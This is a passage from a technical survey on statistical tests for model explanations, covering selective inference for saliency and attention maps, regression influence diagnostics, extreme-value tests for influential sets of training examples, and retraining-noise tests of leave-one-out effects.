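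The replacements therefore need to be plausible but uninformative, such as grass where an animal stood. Gap-filling models for images suit the test because they often produce something like background. Language models are less clearly suitable. If "terrible" is removed from a scathing review, a good language model may often put back the same word or a similar one, which would hide the word's effect.

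Even with a sensible choice of $Q$, the test can detect a feature only if its value is unusual. Suppose a model adds three times a feature to its output, and the replacement values are drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the feature's value is 2.5, only 0.6% of replacements give an output as high, so the feature is significant. If its value is 0.5, 31% of them do, so the feature is not significant, even though the model uses it in the same way.

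A poor replacement can also make the test report an unimportant part of the input as important. In a photograph of an airship, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship with realistic sky reduced this to 0.052. Replacing an empty patch of sky instead reduced it to 0.811, because the generated patch looked unrealistic, so the test reported that patch as important too. A user can at least look at the replacement and discount the finding. Burns and colleagues suggest filtering out such replacements with a second model that judges realism.

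They also moved automatically chosen patches diagonally by one pixel and repeated the test. On average, 75% of the patches reported in either of two runs were reported in both. Some of the disagreement may come from the random replacements rather than the move.

Later papers also test single predictions. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) links such tests to the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. For a fixed model and one input, the test compares the distributions of the model's output with and without the feature's observed value, given a subset of the other features. Like the conditional randomisation test, it requires access to the conditional distribution of the data. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) tests concepts instead of patches and controls the false discovery rate. It treats each test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis,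 in which a large profit is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

### Regions chosen from the same image

In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) object to how Burns and colleagues chose their patches. An image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions, far too many to test, so a person or an object detector picked a few after examining the image. Choosing regions this way can bias the p-values.

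The problem is worse for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that a model is said to rely on. A user will want to test the brightest region, but the map is computed from the same image that the test uses. Suppose an image consists of 100 pixels of standard normal noise, and a crude method highlights the ten pixels with the highest values. Their average will exceed that of the other 90 by about 1.9, which is nearly six standard errors. An ordinary z-test would give a p-value of about 0.00000001, even though the image is pure noise.

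Researchers often avoid such bias by choosing a hypothesis on one half of the data and testing it on the other half. That is impossible here because the explanation concerns one image. Selective inference chooses and tests the hypothesis on the same data but corrects for the choice. It compares the observed statistic only with those from hypothetical images in which the method would have highlighted the same region.

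### The truncated z-test

Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, set out the general procedure. They treat the image $D$ as an unknown true image $\mu$ plus independent normal noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. For a highlighted region $O$ and the remaining pixels $B$, the null hypothesis is that the true image has the same average in both:

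$$H_0: \; \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\mu_i = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\mu_i.$$

The test has five steps:

1. Run the network and the saliency method, and highlight the pixels whose saliency exceeds a fixed threshold.
2. Form a vector $\eta$ with entries $1/|O|$ inside the region and $-1/|B|$ outside, so that $\eta^{\top}D$ is the observed difference in averages. Divide this by its standard error, $\sigma\lVert\eta\rVert$, to get $z_{\text{obs}}$.
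3. Hold fixed everything about the image except this difference. The possible images then form a line, $D(z) = a + bz$, with $b = \sigma\eta/\lVert\eta\rVert$. Increasing $z$ brightens the region evenly and darkens the rest.
4. Find the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of all values of $z$ for which the network would highlight exactly the same region in $D(z)$.
5. Compute the p-value from a standard normal variable $Z$ restricted to that set:

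$$p = P\left(|Z| \ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\middle|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\right).$$

Step 3 removes the unknown parts of $\mu$ from the calculation. Under the null hypothesis, $z$ is standard normal and independent of everything held fixed, so the selection only restricts $z$ to $\mathcal{Z}$. The p-value is then calibrated for each possible region, and therefore on average over regions.

Suppose the network highlights 16 of 256 pixels, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the highlighted pixels are on average 0.775 brighter than the rest. The standard error is 0.258, so $z_{\text{obs}} = 3.0$ and the ordinary p-value is 0.003. If the network would highlight this region only for $z$ between 2.8 and 4, the selective p-value is 0.52, because any image that led to this test would have had a similarly large difference. If the network would highlight the region for every $z$ above 1, the selective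 p-value is 0.009.

Finding $\mathcal{Z}$ is the hard part. Miwa and colleagues use the fact that many convolutional networks, such as those with ReLU units, are piecewise linear. Each pixel's saliency therefore forms straight segments along the line, and a computer can solve for the points where it crosses the threshold. A simpler method also requires every ReLU unit to stay in its observed state, on or off, so that only one segment needs checking. The p-values stay calibrated, but the test loses power. In the example, if the units keep their states only for $z$ between 2.9 and 3.2, the p-value rises from 0.009 to 0.56.

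Searching the whole line is slow for a large network. Shiraishi and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the p-value from the segments searched so far. The search can stop once the upper bound is below 0.05, in which case the null hypothesis is rejected, or once the lower bound is at least 0.05, in which case it is not. In their simulations, this saved time without reducing the test's power.

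### Error rates and power

Miwa and colleagues compare the highlighted region with the same region of a reference image, such as a scan of a healthy brain, rather than with the rest of the image. Their null hypothesis is either that the two regions have equal true averages or that the true images agree at every pixel of the region. They applied the tests at the 5% level to 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The selective test's error rate stayed at the intended level, but the ordinary test rejected too often.

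On 256-pixel images with a bright region placed at random, the selective test had the highest power at every signal strength, ahead of the version that fixes the ReLU units. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible regions, had the lowest power. With 256 pixels, that number is about $10^{77}$, so a region would have to differ by about 19 standard errors to be significant.

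*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention weights to combine information from them. Attention isn't piecewise linear, so the test checks a grid of points along the line, with finer steps where the region might change. In simulations, this test controlled the error rate, but the ordinary test and a permutation test did not.

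Both groups used brain scans with and without tumours. The table gives p-values for their examples.

| Test | Tumour in the image | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miwa and colleagues, equal averages | No | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Miwa and colleagues, equal averages | Yes | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| Miwa and colleagues, every pixel equal | No | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Miwa and colleagues, every pixel equal | Yes | 0.00 | 0.0015 |
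| Shiraishi and colleagues, attention | No | 0.000 | 0.801 |
| Shiraishi and colleagues, attention | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These are illustrations rather than estimates of error rates, since each row comes from a single image.

Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, adapted the test to networks whose input is a graph of connected nodes. Their null hypothesis is that the true features have the same average in the most and least salient nodes. In each setting, they generated 1,000 random graphs of 32 to 256 nodes without any signal. The selective test's error rate stayed at 5%, the ordinary test's was higher, and the Bonferroni correction almost never rejected the null hypothesis. When they shifted a random tenth of the feature values by 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, the selective test again had the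 highest power. Its error rate stayed close to 5% with several kinds of non-normal noise, and also when they estimated the noise from the data.

Another experiment used recordings of brain activity from 55 people watching a rapid series of images. Target images cause a known shift in voltage, while other images cause little or none. Each recording became a graph of 280 nodes, one for each of 28 sensors in each of ten time windows. The selective test generally gave small p-values for targets and large ones for other images, while the ordinary test often gave small p-values for both.

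### A difference in the image or in the model

Shiraishi and colleagues test a null hypothesis that concerns only the average brightness of the true image inside and outside the region. The network only determines which region the analyst tests, and its output appears in neither the hypothesis nor the statistic. They present their p-values as evidence about how a transformer reaches its decisions, but the null hypothesis doesn't support that reading.

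If the network were replaced with a rule that always highlights the middle of the picture, the region would be the same for every $z$ and the test would become an ordinary z-test. It would reject the null hypothesis for a white sheep in the middle of a dark field, which would show only that the sheep is brighter than the field. In most photographs, no two regions have exactly the same true average, so the null hypothesis is false for almost any region the network highlights. The test can also miss a region that the network uses. A classifier might recognise a zebra by its stripes even if the animal is, on average, as bright as the grass. Shiraishi and colleagues note that an analyst could compare other image features by applying filters first. That might detect the stripes, but the test would still only compare parts of the image, not show whether the network used them.

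This may be the right thing to test for a medical scan, because a doctor uses the network mainly to find out whether there is a lesion. The network picks out a region, and the test guards against a region that stands out only because of noise. Similarly, a neuroscientist who uses a network to locate a voltage shift wants to know whether the shift is real.

The result still depends on what counts as noise. Shiraishi and colleagues estimated the noise variance from 100 scans without tumours, so their estimate can include ordinary variation in healthy tissue as well as scanner noise. If the reference is a single healthy brain, a harmless difference in anatomy can also make the null hypothesis false. A significant result is therefore a reason to examine the region but is not enough for a diagnosis.

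Selective inference can also test whether a feature improves a model's fit. In *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) select the features that most reduce a regression's loss, averaged over subsets of the other features. For each selected feature, the null hypothesis is that adding it to any subset of the other selected features would not reduce the penalised loss if the responses contained no noise. With normal noise of known variance, the p-values are exactly calibrated despite the selection. But the tests concern the mean response over a whole dataset, not one prediction.

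To find out whether a classifier used a region of one image, an analyst has to change the region and observe the output. A region can differ from its surroundings and still have little effect on the prediction. In the photograph of the two impalas, a test of brightness might well distinguish the left impala from its surroundings, yet removing it hardly affected the classifier's prediction.

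## Judging a training example against ordinary sampling variation

Every training set has a most influential example, so finding one is not evidence of anything unusual. An analyst can judge whether an example has too much influence by comparing it with the most influential examples that random sampling ordinarily produces. Statisticians have worked out this comparison mainly for linear regression, where the effect of removing an example has an exact formula.

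### Leverage and the leave-one-out formula

Take a linear regression with $n$ examples and $p$ coefficients. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row of features $x_i$ per example, $\hat\theta$ the fitted coefficients and $r_i$ the residual of example $i$. The example's leverage is

$$h_i = x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i.$$

The leverage $h_i$ measures how unusual the features of example $i$ are, regardless of its response. Raising that response by one unit raises the model's prediction for the example by $h_i$. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $p$, so their average is $p/n$. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, give special attention to examples with more than twice the average leverage.

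Removing example $i$ changes the coefficients by exactly

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-i} = \frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i r_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

The influence function gives the same expression without the division by $1 - h_i$, so it underestimates the effect of high-leverage examples. In the earlier example of predicting the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, every leverage is 1/4, and dividing the influence function's estimate of −1.5 by 3/4 gives the true change, −2.

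### Three rules of thumb and a test

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, condensed the change in all the coefficients into one number, now known as Cook's distance:

$$D_i = \frac{(\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta)^{\top}X^{\top}X(\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta)}{p\,s^2} = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance, and $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error, $s\sqrt{1-h_i}$. An example can have a large distance because the model fits it badly, because its features are unusual, or for both reasons. With three coefficients, an example with $t_i = 1$ and leverage 0.9 has a distance of 3, and so does one with $t_i = 3$ and leverage 0.5.

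Cook's analysis of American employment from 1947 to 1962 shows why both the residual and leverage matter. The largest distance was for 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, although other years had larger standardised residuals and higher leverage. The largest standardised residual was for 1956, but that year's distance was less than half that of 1951.

Cook compares $D_i$ with the F distribution that defines confidence regions for the coefficients. If $D_i$ equals the median of that distribution, removing the example moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% confidence region. This puts the change on a familiar scale, but the comparison isn't a test, because $D_i$ doesn't follow that F distribution under any null hypothesis about example $i$. In a regression with 1,000 examples and two coefficients, an example with $t_i = 4$ would need about 40 times the average leverage to reach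 the median.

A related measure, DFBETAS, is the change in one coefficient divided by that coefficient's standard error, with the noise estimated from the other examples. SAS's *The REG Procedure* gives two cut-offs that Belsley, Kuh and Welsch recommended in 1980, a general cut-off of 2 and a size-adjusted cut-off of $2/\sqrt{n}$. The $\sqrt{n}$ appears because, with a single feature, DFBETAS is roughly the standardised feature times the standardised residual, divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

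If both are standard normal and independent, their product lies beyond ±2 about 6% of the time. The cut-off is therefore close to a 5% test for an example the analyst picked in advance. But in an ordinary sample of 1,000, about 60 examples will exceed it, and the largest product in absolute value will typically be about three times the cut-off. Konrad and Kuschnig make the same distinction between randomly selected and most influential observations.

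Among the classical diagnostics, only the studentised residual provides a real test. It is $r_i$ divided by its standard error, as before, but with the noise estimated without example $i$. If the errors are normal and the example follows the same model as the rest, this residual has a t distribution with $n - p - 1$ degrees of freedom. An analyst who tests the largest residual must allow for having searched all $n$, usually with a Bonferroni correction.

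Course notes from Rutgers University test for outliers in a regression on 50 countries. Zambia has the largest studentised residual, 2.85, well above the cut-off of 2.02 for a single test. Its p-value is about 0.007, but multiplying by 50 to account for testing every country gives 0.33, so Zambia isn't a significant outlier.

The null hypothesis in RDocumentation's *outlierTest*, a widely available version of this test, is that the example's expected response has not shifted away from the model, which concerns fit rather than influence. Suppose the two examples with a Cook's distance of 3 come from a dataset of 27. The one with leverage 0.5 has a corrected p-value of about 0.03, while the one with leverage 0.9 has an uncorrected p-value of 0.33. Removing either would move the coefficients equally far, but the test detects only the first.

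| Tool | What it measures | Usual cut-off | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | unusual features | $2p/n$ | rule of thumb |
| Cook's distance | change in all coefficients | a percentile of the F distribution | rule of thumb |
| DFBETAS | change in one coefficient | $2/\sqrt{n}$ | rule of thumb |
| Studentised residual | poor fit | t distribution with Bonferroni correction | test, but not of influence |

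Welsch and Kuh considered turning the influence measures into formal tests, since the distribution of the studentised residual is known. They advised against it because such tests would put too much emphasis on residuals. Martin and Roberts (2010) instead approximated the sampling distribution of influence measures by resampling the data. An influential example would contaminate many of the resamples, so they used the jackknife-after-bootstrap, which judges each example against the resamples that omit it.

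### Removing a set exactly

Examples can also be influential as a group. If eight responses are 0 and two are 10, the mean is 2. Removing one of the 10s lowers it by 0.89, but removing both lowers it by 2, more than twice as much. An analyst who looks only at single examples can miss such a group, because removing one member leaves the influence of the others in place.

Konrad and Kuschnig derive the exact effect of removing any set $S$. The fitted coefficients solve the normal equations, $X^{\top}X\hat\theta = X^{\top}y$. Split both sides into the examples in $S$ and the rest:

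$$X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}\hat\theta + X_S^{\top}X_S\hat\theta = X_{-S}^{\top}y_{-S} + X_S^{\top}y_S.$$

Moving the second term to the right turns the responses in $S$ into residuals, because $y_S - X_S\hat\theta = r_S$:

$$X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}\hat\theta = X_{-S}^{\top}y_{-S} + X_S^{\top}r_S.$$

The coefficients fitted without $S$ satisfy $X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}\hat\theta_{-S} = X_{-S}^{\top}y_{-S}$. Subtracting this and inverting the matrix gives

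$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-S} = \left(X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}\right)^{-1}X_S^{\top}r_S.$$

No refitting is necessary, since the residuals come from the original model. The formula also covers ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, if $\lambda I$ is added to the matrix before inverting. With a single feature and no intercept, it becomes

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}.$$

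In the example with two 10s, every $x_i$ is 1 and both residuals are 8, so the formula gives 16/8 = 2. Each removal adds to the numerator and shrinks the denominator, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

### Why a maximum needs its own distribution

Konrad and Kuschnig's null hypothesis is that the largest influence of any set of size $k$ reflects natural sampling variation. A test that compared this maximum with the distribution for a randomly chosen set would reject the null far too often. In a presentation of their paper, they give p-values from this naive test for the most influential observation in each of seven randomised trials of microcredit. The p-values range from 0.000004 to 0.0023, but none would be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for the number of observations in each trial, which ranges from 961 to 16,560.

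The Bonferroni correction is practical for single examples but not for sets of examples. A dataset of 100 examples contains about 17 trillion sets of ten, so a set would need a p-value below $3 \times 10^{-15}$ to be significant. Most of these sets also overlap heavily, which makes the correction much stricter than necessary.

Extreme value theory describes the maximum directly. If a single draw falls below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, the largest of $N$ independent draws does so with probability $F(x)^N$. As $N$ grows, the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families. One of them, the Weibull, has an upper limit, and influence has none. The other two are

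$$\text{Gumbel:}\;\; P(\max \le x) = e^{-e^{-(x-a)/b}}, \qquad \text{Fréchet:}\;\; P(\max \le x) = e^{-\left((x-a)/b\right)^{-\xi}} \;\text{ for } x > a,$$

where $a$ sets the location, $b$ the scale and $\xi$ the shape. They differ most in their upper tails. Far above $a$, each further step of $2.3b$ makes a Gumbel maximum ten times rarer. For a Fréchet maximum with $\xi = 5$, the distance from $a$ has to double to make the maximum 32 times rarer, so very large values remain plausible.

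Which family applies depends on the tails of the features and residuals, and on the size of the set:

- For sets of fixed size, the denominator in the single-feature formula is a sum over nearly all the data and hardly varies, so the numerator decides. If the feature or the residual has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding $x$ falls only like $x^{-\xi}$, one enormous product can dominate the numerator. The limit is then Fréchet, with the shape $\xi$ of the heavier tail.
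- If both tails are lighter than any such power, as with normal distributions, the limit for sets of fixed size is Gumbel.
- For sets that grow with the sample but make up a shrinking share of it, Konrad and Kuschnig argue that the limit is Gumbel as long as the products $x_i r_i$ have a finite variance. The numerator is then a sum of many terms, and the central limit theorem tames it.

The argument for growing sets is the weakest of the three. It applies the central limit theorem as if the set were an ordinary sample, although its members were selected for being extreme. The influences of overlapping sets are also dependent, while the classical theory assumes independent draws. Konrad and Kuschnig acknowledge the dependence and suggest that more general theory could handle it.

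They checked the shape of the limit in simulations with normal and heavy-tailed data, using 1,000 datasets per setting. For normal features and residuals, the theory predicts $1/\xi = 0$, and the average estimate was 0.04 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 1,000. When both were heavy-tailed, the prediction was 0.2 and the estimates averaged 0.21 at both sample sizes. Convergence was slower when only the feature was heavy-tailed, and the average estimate was 0.16 with 1,000 observations.

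### From block maxima to a p-value

A dataset has only one maximum, so an analyst can't estimate $a$ and $b$ from it directly. The test by Konrad and Kuschnig creates more maxima by dividing the data:

1. Estimate how heavy the tails are, and choose the Gumbel or Fréchet family accordingly.
2. Set the suspected set aside, and divide the other examples into $M$ blocks of equal size.
3. In each block, find the largest influence of any set of size $k$.
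4. Fit the chosen distribution to these $M$ block maxima by maximum likelihood.
5. Correct for the size of the blocks, and compute the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed influence.

For the Gumbel distribution, the correction in step 5 is simple. The maximum of the whole sample is the largest of $M$ block maxima, so its distribution function is that of a block maximum raised to the power $M$:

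$$\left(e^{-e^{-(x-a)/b}}\right)^M = e^{-M e^{-(x-a)/b}} = e^{-e^{-(x - a - b\log M)/b}}.$$

This is again a Gumbel distribution, with the location raised by $b \log M$. That shift accounts only for the larger number of candidates. The block maxima must also be on the scale of the full sample, because one example has about $M$ times as much influence on a regression fitted to a single block as on one fitted to all the data.

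Setting the suspected examples aside keeps them from inflating the distribution the analyst compares them with. But if they are ordinary, this removes the largest ordinary values and makes the p-value somewhat too small.

Konrad and Kuschnig apply the test to a disputed finding in economics. Rugged terrain generally goes with lower incomes, but a study by Nunn and Puga found the opposite in Africa. Later work by Kuschnig and others suggested that a few small countries, above all the Seychelles, might be responsible. The Seychelles and Lesotho together shift the coefficient by 0.046. The fitted Gumbel distribution has location 0.036 and scale 0.007, so the observed influence lies $(0.046 - 0.036)/0.007 = 1.43$ scale units above the location, and

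$$p = 1 - e^{-e^{-1.43}} = 1 - e^{-0.24} \approx 0.21.$$

Konrad and Kuschnig report a p-value of 0.216 from unrounded figures. About one ordinary sample in five would contain a pair with this much influence, so the result isn't significant.

The Seychelles alone shift the coefficient by 0.077 (p < 0.001). Lesotho shifts it in the opposite direction, so the two countries together have a smaller, non-significant effect even though the Seychelles' own influence is excessive. The Seychelles are also excessively influential when paired with Rwanda (p = 0.001), the Comoros (p = 0.004) or Eswatini (p < 0.001). These results cast doubt on the claim that ruggedness helps African economies in general, but not on the accuracy of the data for the Seychelles.

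### Large shifts and excessive ones

Konrad and Kuschnig also tested sets in several standard datasets:

| Data and coefficient | Examples removed | Coefficient before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows, head and tarsus length | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011, 0.219 | p < 0.001 |
| Sparrows, head and tarsus length | 2 of 1,295 | 0.011, 0.288 | p < 0.001 |
| Law School, race recorded as "Other" | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041, 0.112 | not significant |
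| Law School, race recorded as "Other" | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041, −0.022 | p = 0.019 |
| Adult Income, male | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062, 0.099 | not significant |
| Adult Income, male | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062, 0.021 | not significant |
| Boston Housing, crime rate | 6 of 506 | −0.108, −0.035 | p = 0.001 |

The clearest case is the sparrow data, where the test led to likely errors in the measurements of the two birds. For one bird, someone probably entered the head and tarsus (lower leg) measurements in the wrong columns, since both would be typical if exchanged. The other bird has the same value for both.

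In Boston, the crime rate has a heavy tail, with an estimated $1/\xi$ of 0.29, so Konrad and Kuschnig used the Fréchet distribution. Large influences are less surprising under this distribution, but the six examples were still significant.

Removing a set of examples can overturn a conclusion even when the set's influence is not excessive by the test. In the Law School data, removing 77 people reverses the sign of the coefficient and makes the new value significant, but this change is within ordinary sampling variation. Only 378 people in the data are recorded as "Other", so the 77 are about a fifth of them, and removing the most influential fifth of a group can be expected to change its coefficient a lot. The original conclusion is still fragile. An analyst who wants to know whether a result survives the loss of a few examples needs the size of the shift, which the test's p-value doesn't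 measure.

The significant result for 17 people is harder to interpret. If the 77 people have roughly equal leverage, removing the 17 most influential of them should raise the coefficient by nearly 0.03. Removing the 17 in the table raises it by only 0.019, so they don't seem to be the 17 whose removal would raise it most. A set with a smaller effect than that maximum should be less likely to be significant.

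When a set is excessively influential, Konrad and Kuschnig recommend finding out why, analysing it separately and reporting the results with and without it. They recommend removing it only if it reflects measurement error or is irrelevant to the pattern of interest.

### Finding the set

The test requires the most influential set in every block, but checking all sets is rarely possible. Konrad and Kuschnig used a greedy search, which removes the most influential example, recalculates, and then removes the next most influential one.

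Greedy search can miss the most influential set. Suppose we want the most influential pair, and the squared features of all examples add up to 10. Example A has $x_i r_i = 4$ and $x_i^2 = 0.25$, while B and C each have $x_i r_i = 3$ and $x_i^2 = 2$. A has the most influence alone, 4/9.75 = 0.41, compared with 3/8 = 0.375 for B or C. A greedy search takes A first, then adds B or C, and reaches 7/7.75 = 0.90. But B and C together have more influence, 6/6 = 1.

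Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a search that always finds the best set for this formula. The search starts with a guess $\eta$ for the maximum influence, gives every example the value $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, and takes the $k$ examples with the highest values. The influence of this set becomes the new guess. In the example, $\eta = 0$ selects A and B, whose influence is 0.90. With $\eta = 0.90$, A has a value of 4.23 and B and C each have 4.81, so the search switches to B and C. The next round selects them again, and the search stops.

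In simulations small enough to check every set, this method always found the best one, while greedy search sometimes failed. The method needed a median of three rounds, and it took less than 0.2 seconds to find the best set of 100,000 examples from a million. In most real datasets, greedy search came close to the maximum influence even when it chose different examples. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, however, one early choice kept greedy search from reaching the maximum, and it fell further short as the sets became larger.

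If the search misses the most influential set in some blocks, the test underestimates how large the maxima ordinarily are. Its p-values will then be too small if the suspected set came from a better search. The exact method could remove this source of error for a single coefficient, provided that the adjustments for other features stay fixed when examples are removed.

### Estimated tails and dependent residuals

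The fitted parameters are also uncertain. The four pairs that include the Seychelles have estimated locations between 0.027 and 0.036, depending on which other country the analyst sets aside. Comparing the Seychelles and Lesotho with the distribution fitted for the Seychelles and Rwanda (location 0.028, scale 0.006) would have given a p-value of 0.049 instead of 0.216. In simulations, Konrad and Kuschnig found that the scale estimates were slightly too low in small samples, which makes p-values too small. They describe their test as deliberately conservative, but they simulated only the fitted distributions and did not measure how often the whole procedure rejects a true null hypothesis.

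The theory also assumes that features and residuals are independent. This fails if the noise grows with the feature, as when spending varies more among rich households than among poor ones. Suppose the feature has a tail with $\xi = 5$ and the residual is proportional to the feature times normal noise. The product $x_i r_i$ then has a tail like that of the squared feature, with $\xi = 2.5$. A test that used $\xi = 5$ would flag ordinary influence as excessive. Estimating the tail from the products, instead of from each factor, would reveal the problem.

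### Beyond linear regression

Several classical tools have versions for other models. *outlierTest* covers linear mixed models and generalised linear models, including logistic regression. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* uses a form of Cook's distance to find samples with outlying counts for a gene. *Perturbation and scaled Cook's distance* (2012) covers models defined by a likelihood, where each deleted unit may be a group of measurements and group sizes may differ greatly. These methods measure influence or test for outliers, but they don't give the distribution of the largest influence found in ordinary samples.

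The exact search extends to partially linear models, in which the feature of interest has a linear effect and the other features can have any form of effect. As in the test of Shah and Peters, the analyst first predicts both the response and the feature of interest from the other features. The search then runs on the residuals from both predictions. In large samples, it approximates the influence that an analyst would calculate with perfect predictions. It recovers the exact set only if the best set is clearly ahead of the second best.

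Konrad and Kuschnig also tried the search on a model that predicts how similar people will judge two sentences to be. A pretrained transformer turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a linear regression used the similarity of the two lists as its only feature. For one pair of sentences with a predicted similarity of 0.81, removing training pairs could push the prediction above 1, the top of the scale, but this required removing at least 2,545 of the 5,749 pairs. Konrad and Kuschnig describe the model as substantially sensitive, but without a null distribution it is hard to say whether this amount of influence is large or small.

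A formal test for such influential sets remains future work, as do versions of the original test for generalised linear models and tree-based methods. The exact removal formula doesn't apply to a whole neural network, where an example's influence also varies with training noise. Panda and colleagues judge influence against that noise.

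## Judging a training example against the noise of retraining

Removing an example from a linear regression has one exact effect, but retraining a deep network usually changes its output even when the data stay the same. In retraining tests, such as the twenty-run experiment with the dalmatian, an example therefore counts as influential only if removing it changes the output more than retraining on the same data does.

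The amount of noise depends on the task. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* compares two variances. The first is the variance in a model's output between retrainings on the same random subset of the data, and the second is the variance in its expected output between subsets. The first was 3.43 times the second for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 times for BERT deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 times for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The subsets differ in many examples, and one example accounts for only a small part of the variance between them. Its effect is therefore much harder to detect than the difference between subsets in all three cases.

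### A t-test on repeated runs

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues tested leave-one-out effects against this noise. For each training example, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it. They also saved every network after each of its last five epochs (passes through the data), which gave $T = 50$ models on each side. The estimated effect is the average difference in loss on the test example,

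$$\bar\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}^{(t)}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta^{(t)})\right],$$

and the null hypothesis is that its expected value is zero. They applied a t-test to every pair of a training and a test image, using a small convolutional network and either 150 handwritten digits of three kinds from the MNIST collection or 500 CIFAR-10 images. They ran the same test on scores computed from gradients, including the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two images. The table gives average p-values.

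| Data | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.623 for the leave-one-out effect on CIFAR-10 with varied batches, possibly from runs without the extra checkpoints.)

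Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise is larger than the influence of most single training examples, and that attribution is trustworthy only for the few training-test pairs where it is not. In one analysis they select those pairs by requiring a p-value below 0.05. Even if no training image had any influence, exactly calibrated p-values would fall below 0.05 for about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs.

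The gradient cosine has the lowest p-values throughout, but this doesn't make it a better measure of influence. In the MNIST experiment that Nguyen and colleagues examined most closely, the average estimates from the gradient methods did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effects. The estimates agreed much better with the effect of taking one more training step on the training image.

The p-values also rose with a larger model. When a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network, with batches varying, the average p-value for the leave-one-out effect went from 0.025 to 0.786 on MNIST and from 0.623 to 0.777 on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the model's complexity, which allows more noise. But a smaller effect can also raise the p-value, and one digit out of 150 may have had less effect on the transformer because it was pretrained on other images and they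 fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. A convolutional network with one more layer had slightly more trainable parameters than the transformer, yet its average on MNIST was 0.370, close to the 0.331 of the smaller network (both with varied starting parameters).

The evidence on training set size is mixed too. With varied starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.058 for 30 digits, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. For the full MNIST set of 60,000, it was 0.761 in a sample of 1,000 pairs.

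### Why the p-values are hard to interpret

The test's stated standard error is $s/T$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the $T^2$ differences in loss between each model trained with the example and each model trained without it. Dividing by $T$ would be right if the differences were independent, but with $T = 50$, all 2,500 come from only 100 models. If each loss has variance $\sigma^2$ and the models are independent, $s^2$ is about $2\sigma^2$, and the average effect has variance $2\sigma^2/T$ instead of $2\sigma^2/T^2$. The stated standard error is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, or about 7, and a test at the 0.05 level would reject a true null hypothesis 78% of the time.

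The checkpoints add to the problem, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Suppose an analyst has ten runs on each side and gets $t = 0.5$, for a p-value of 0.62. Copying each loss five times adds no information, but it raises $T$ from 10 to 50 and $t$ to 2.5, which lowers the p-value to about 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues report that their results became more stable, meaning that p-values fell, as they included more checkpoints. The formula alone could produce some of that decrease.

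All this should make the p-values too small, yet many of them look too large. Let $r$ be the true standard error divided by the stated one. If no example has any influence, the average p-value is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{r},$$

which is 0.5 for a correct standard error and 0.09 for one that is seven times too small. Real influence would lower the average further. Averages of 0.692 and 0.786 are therefore possible only if the standard error overstated the noise.

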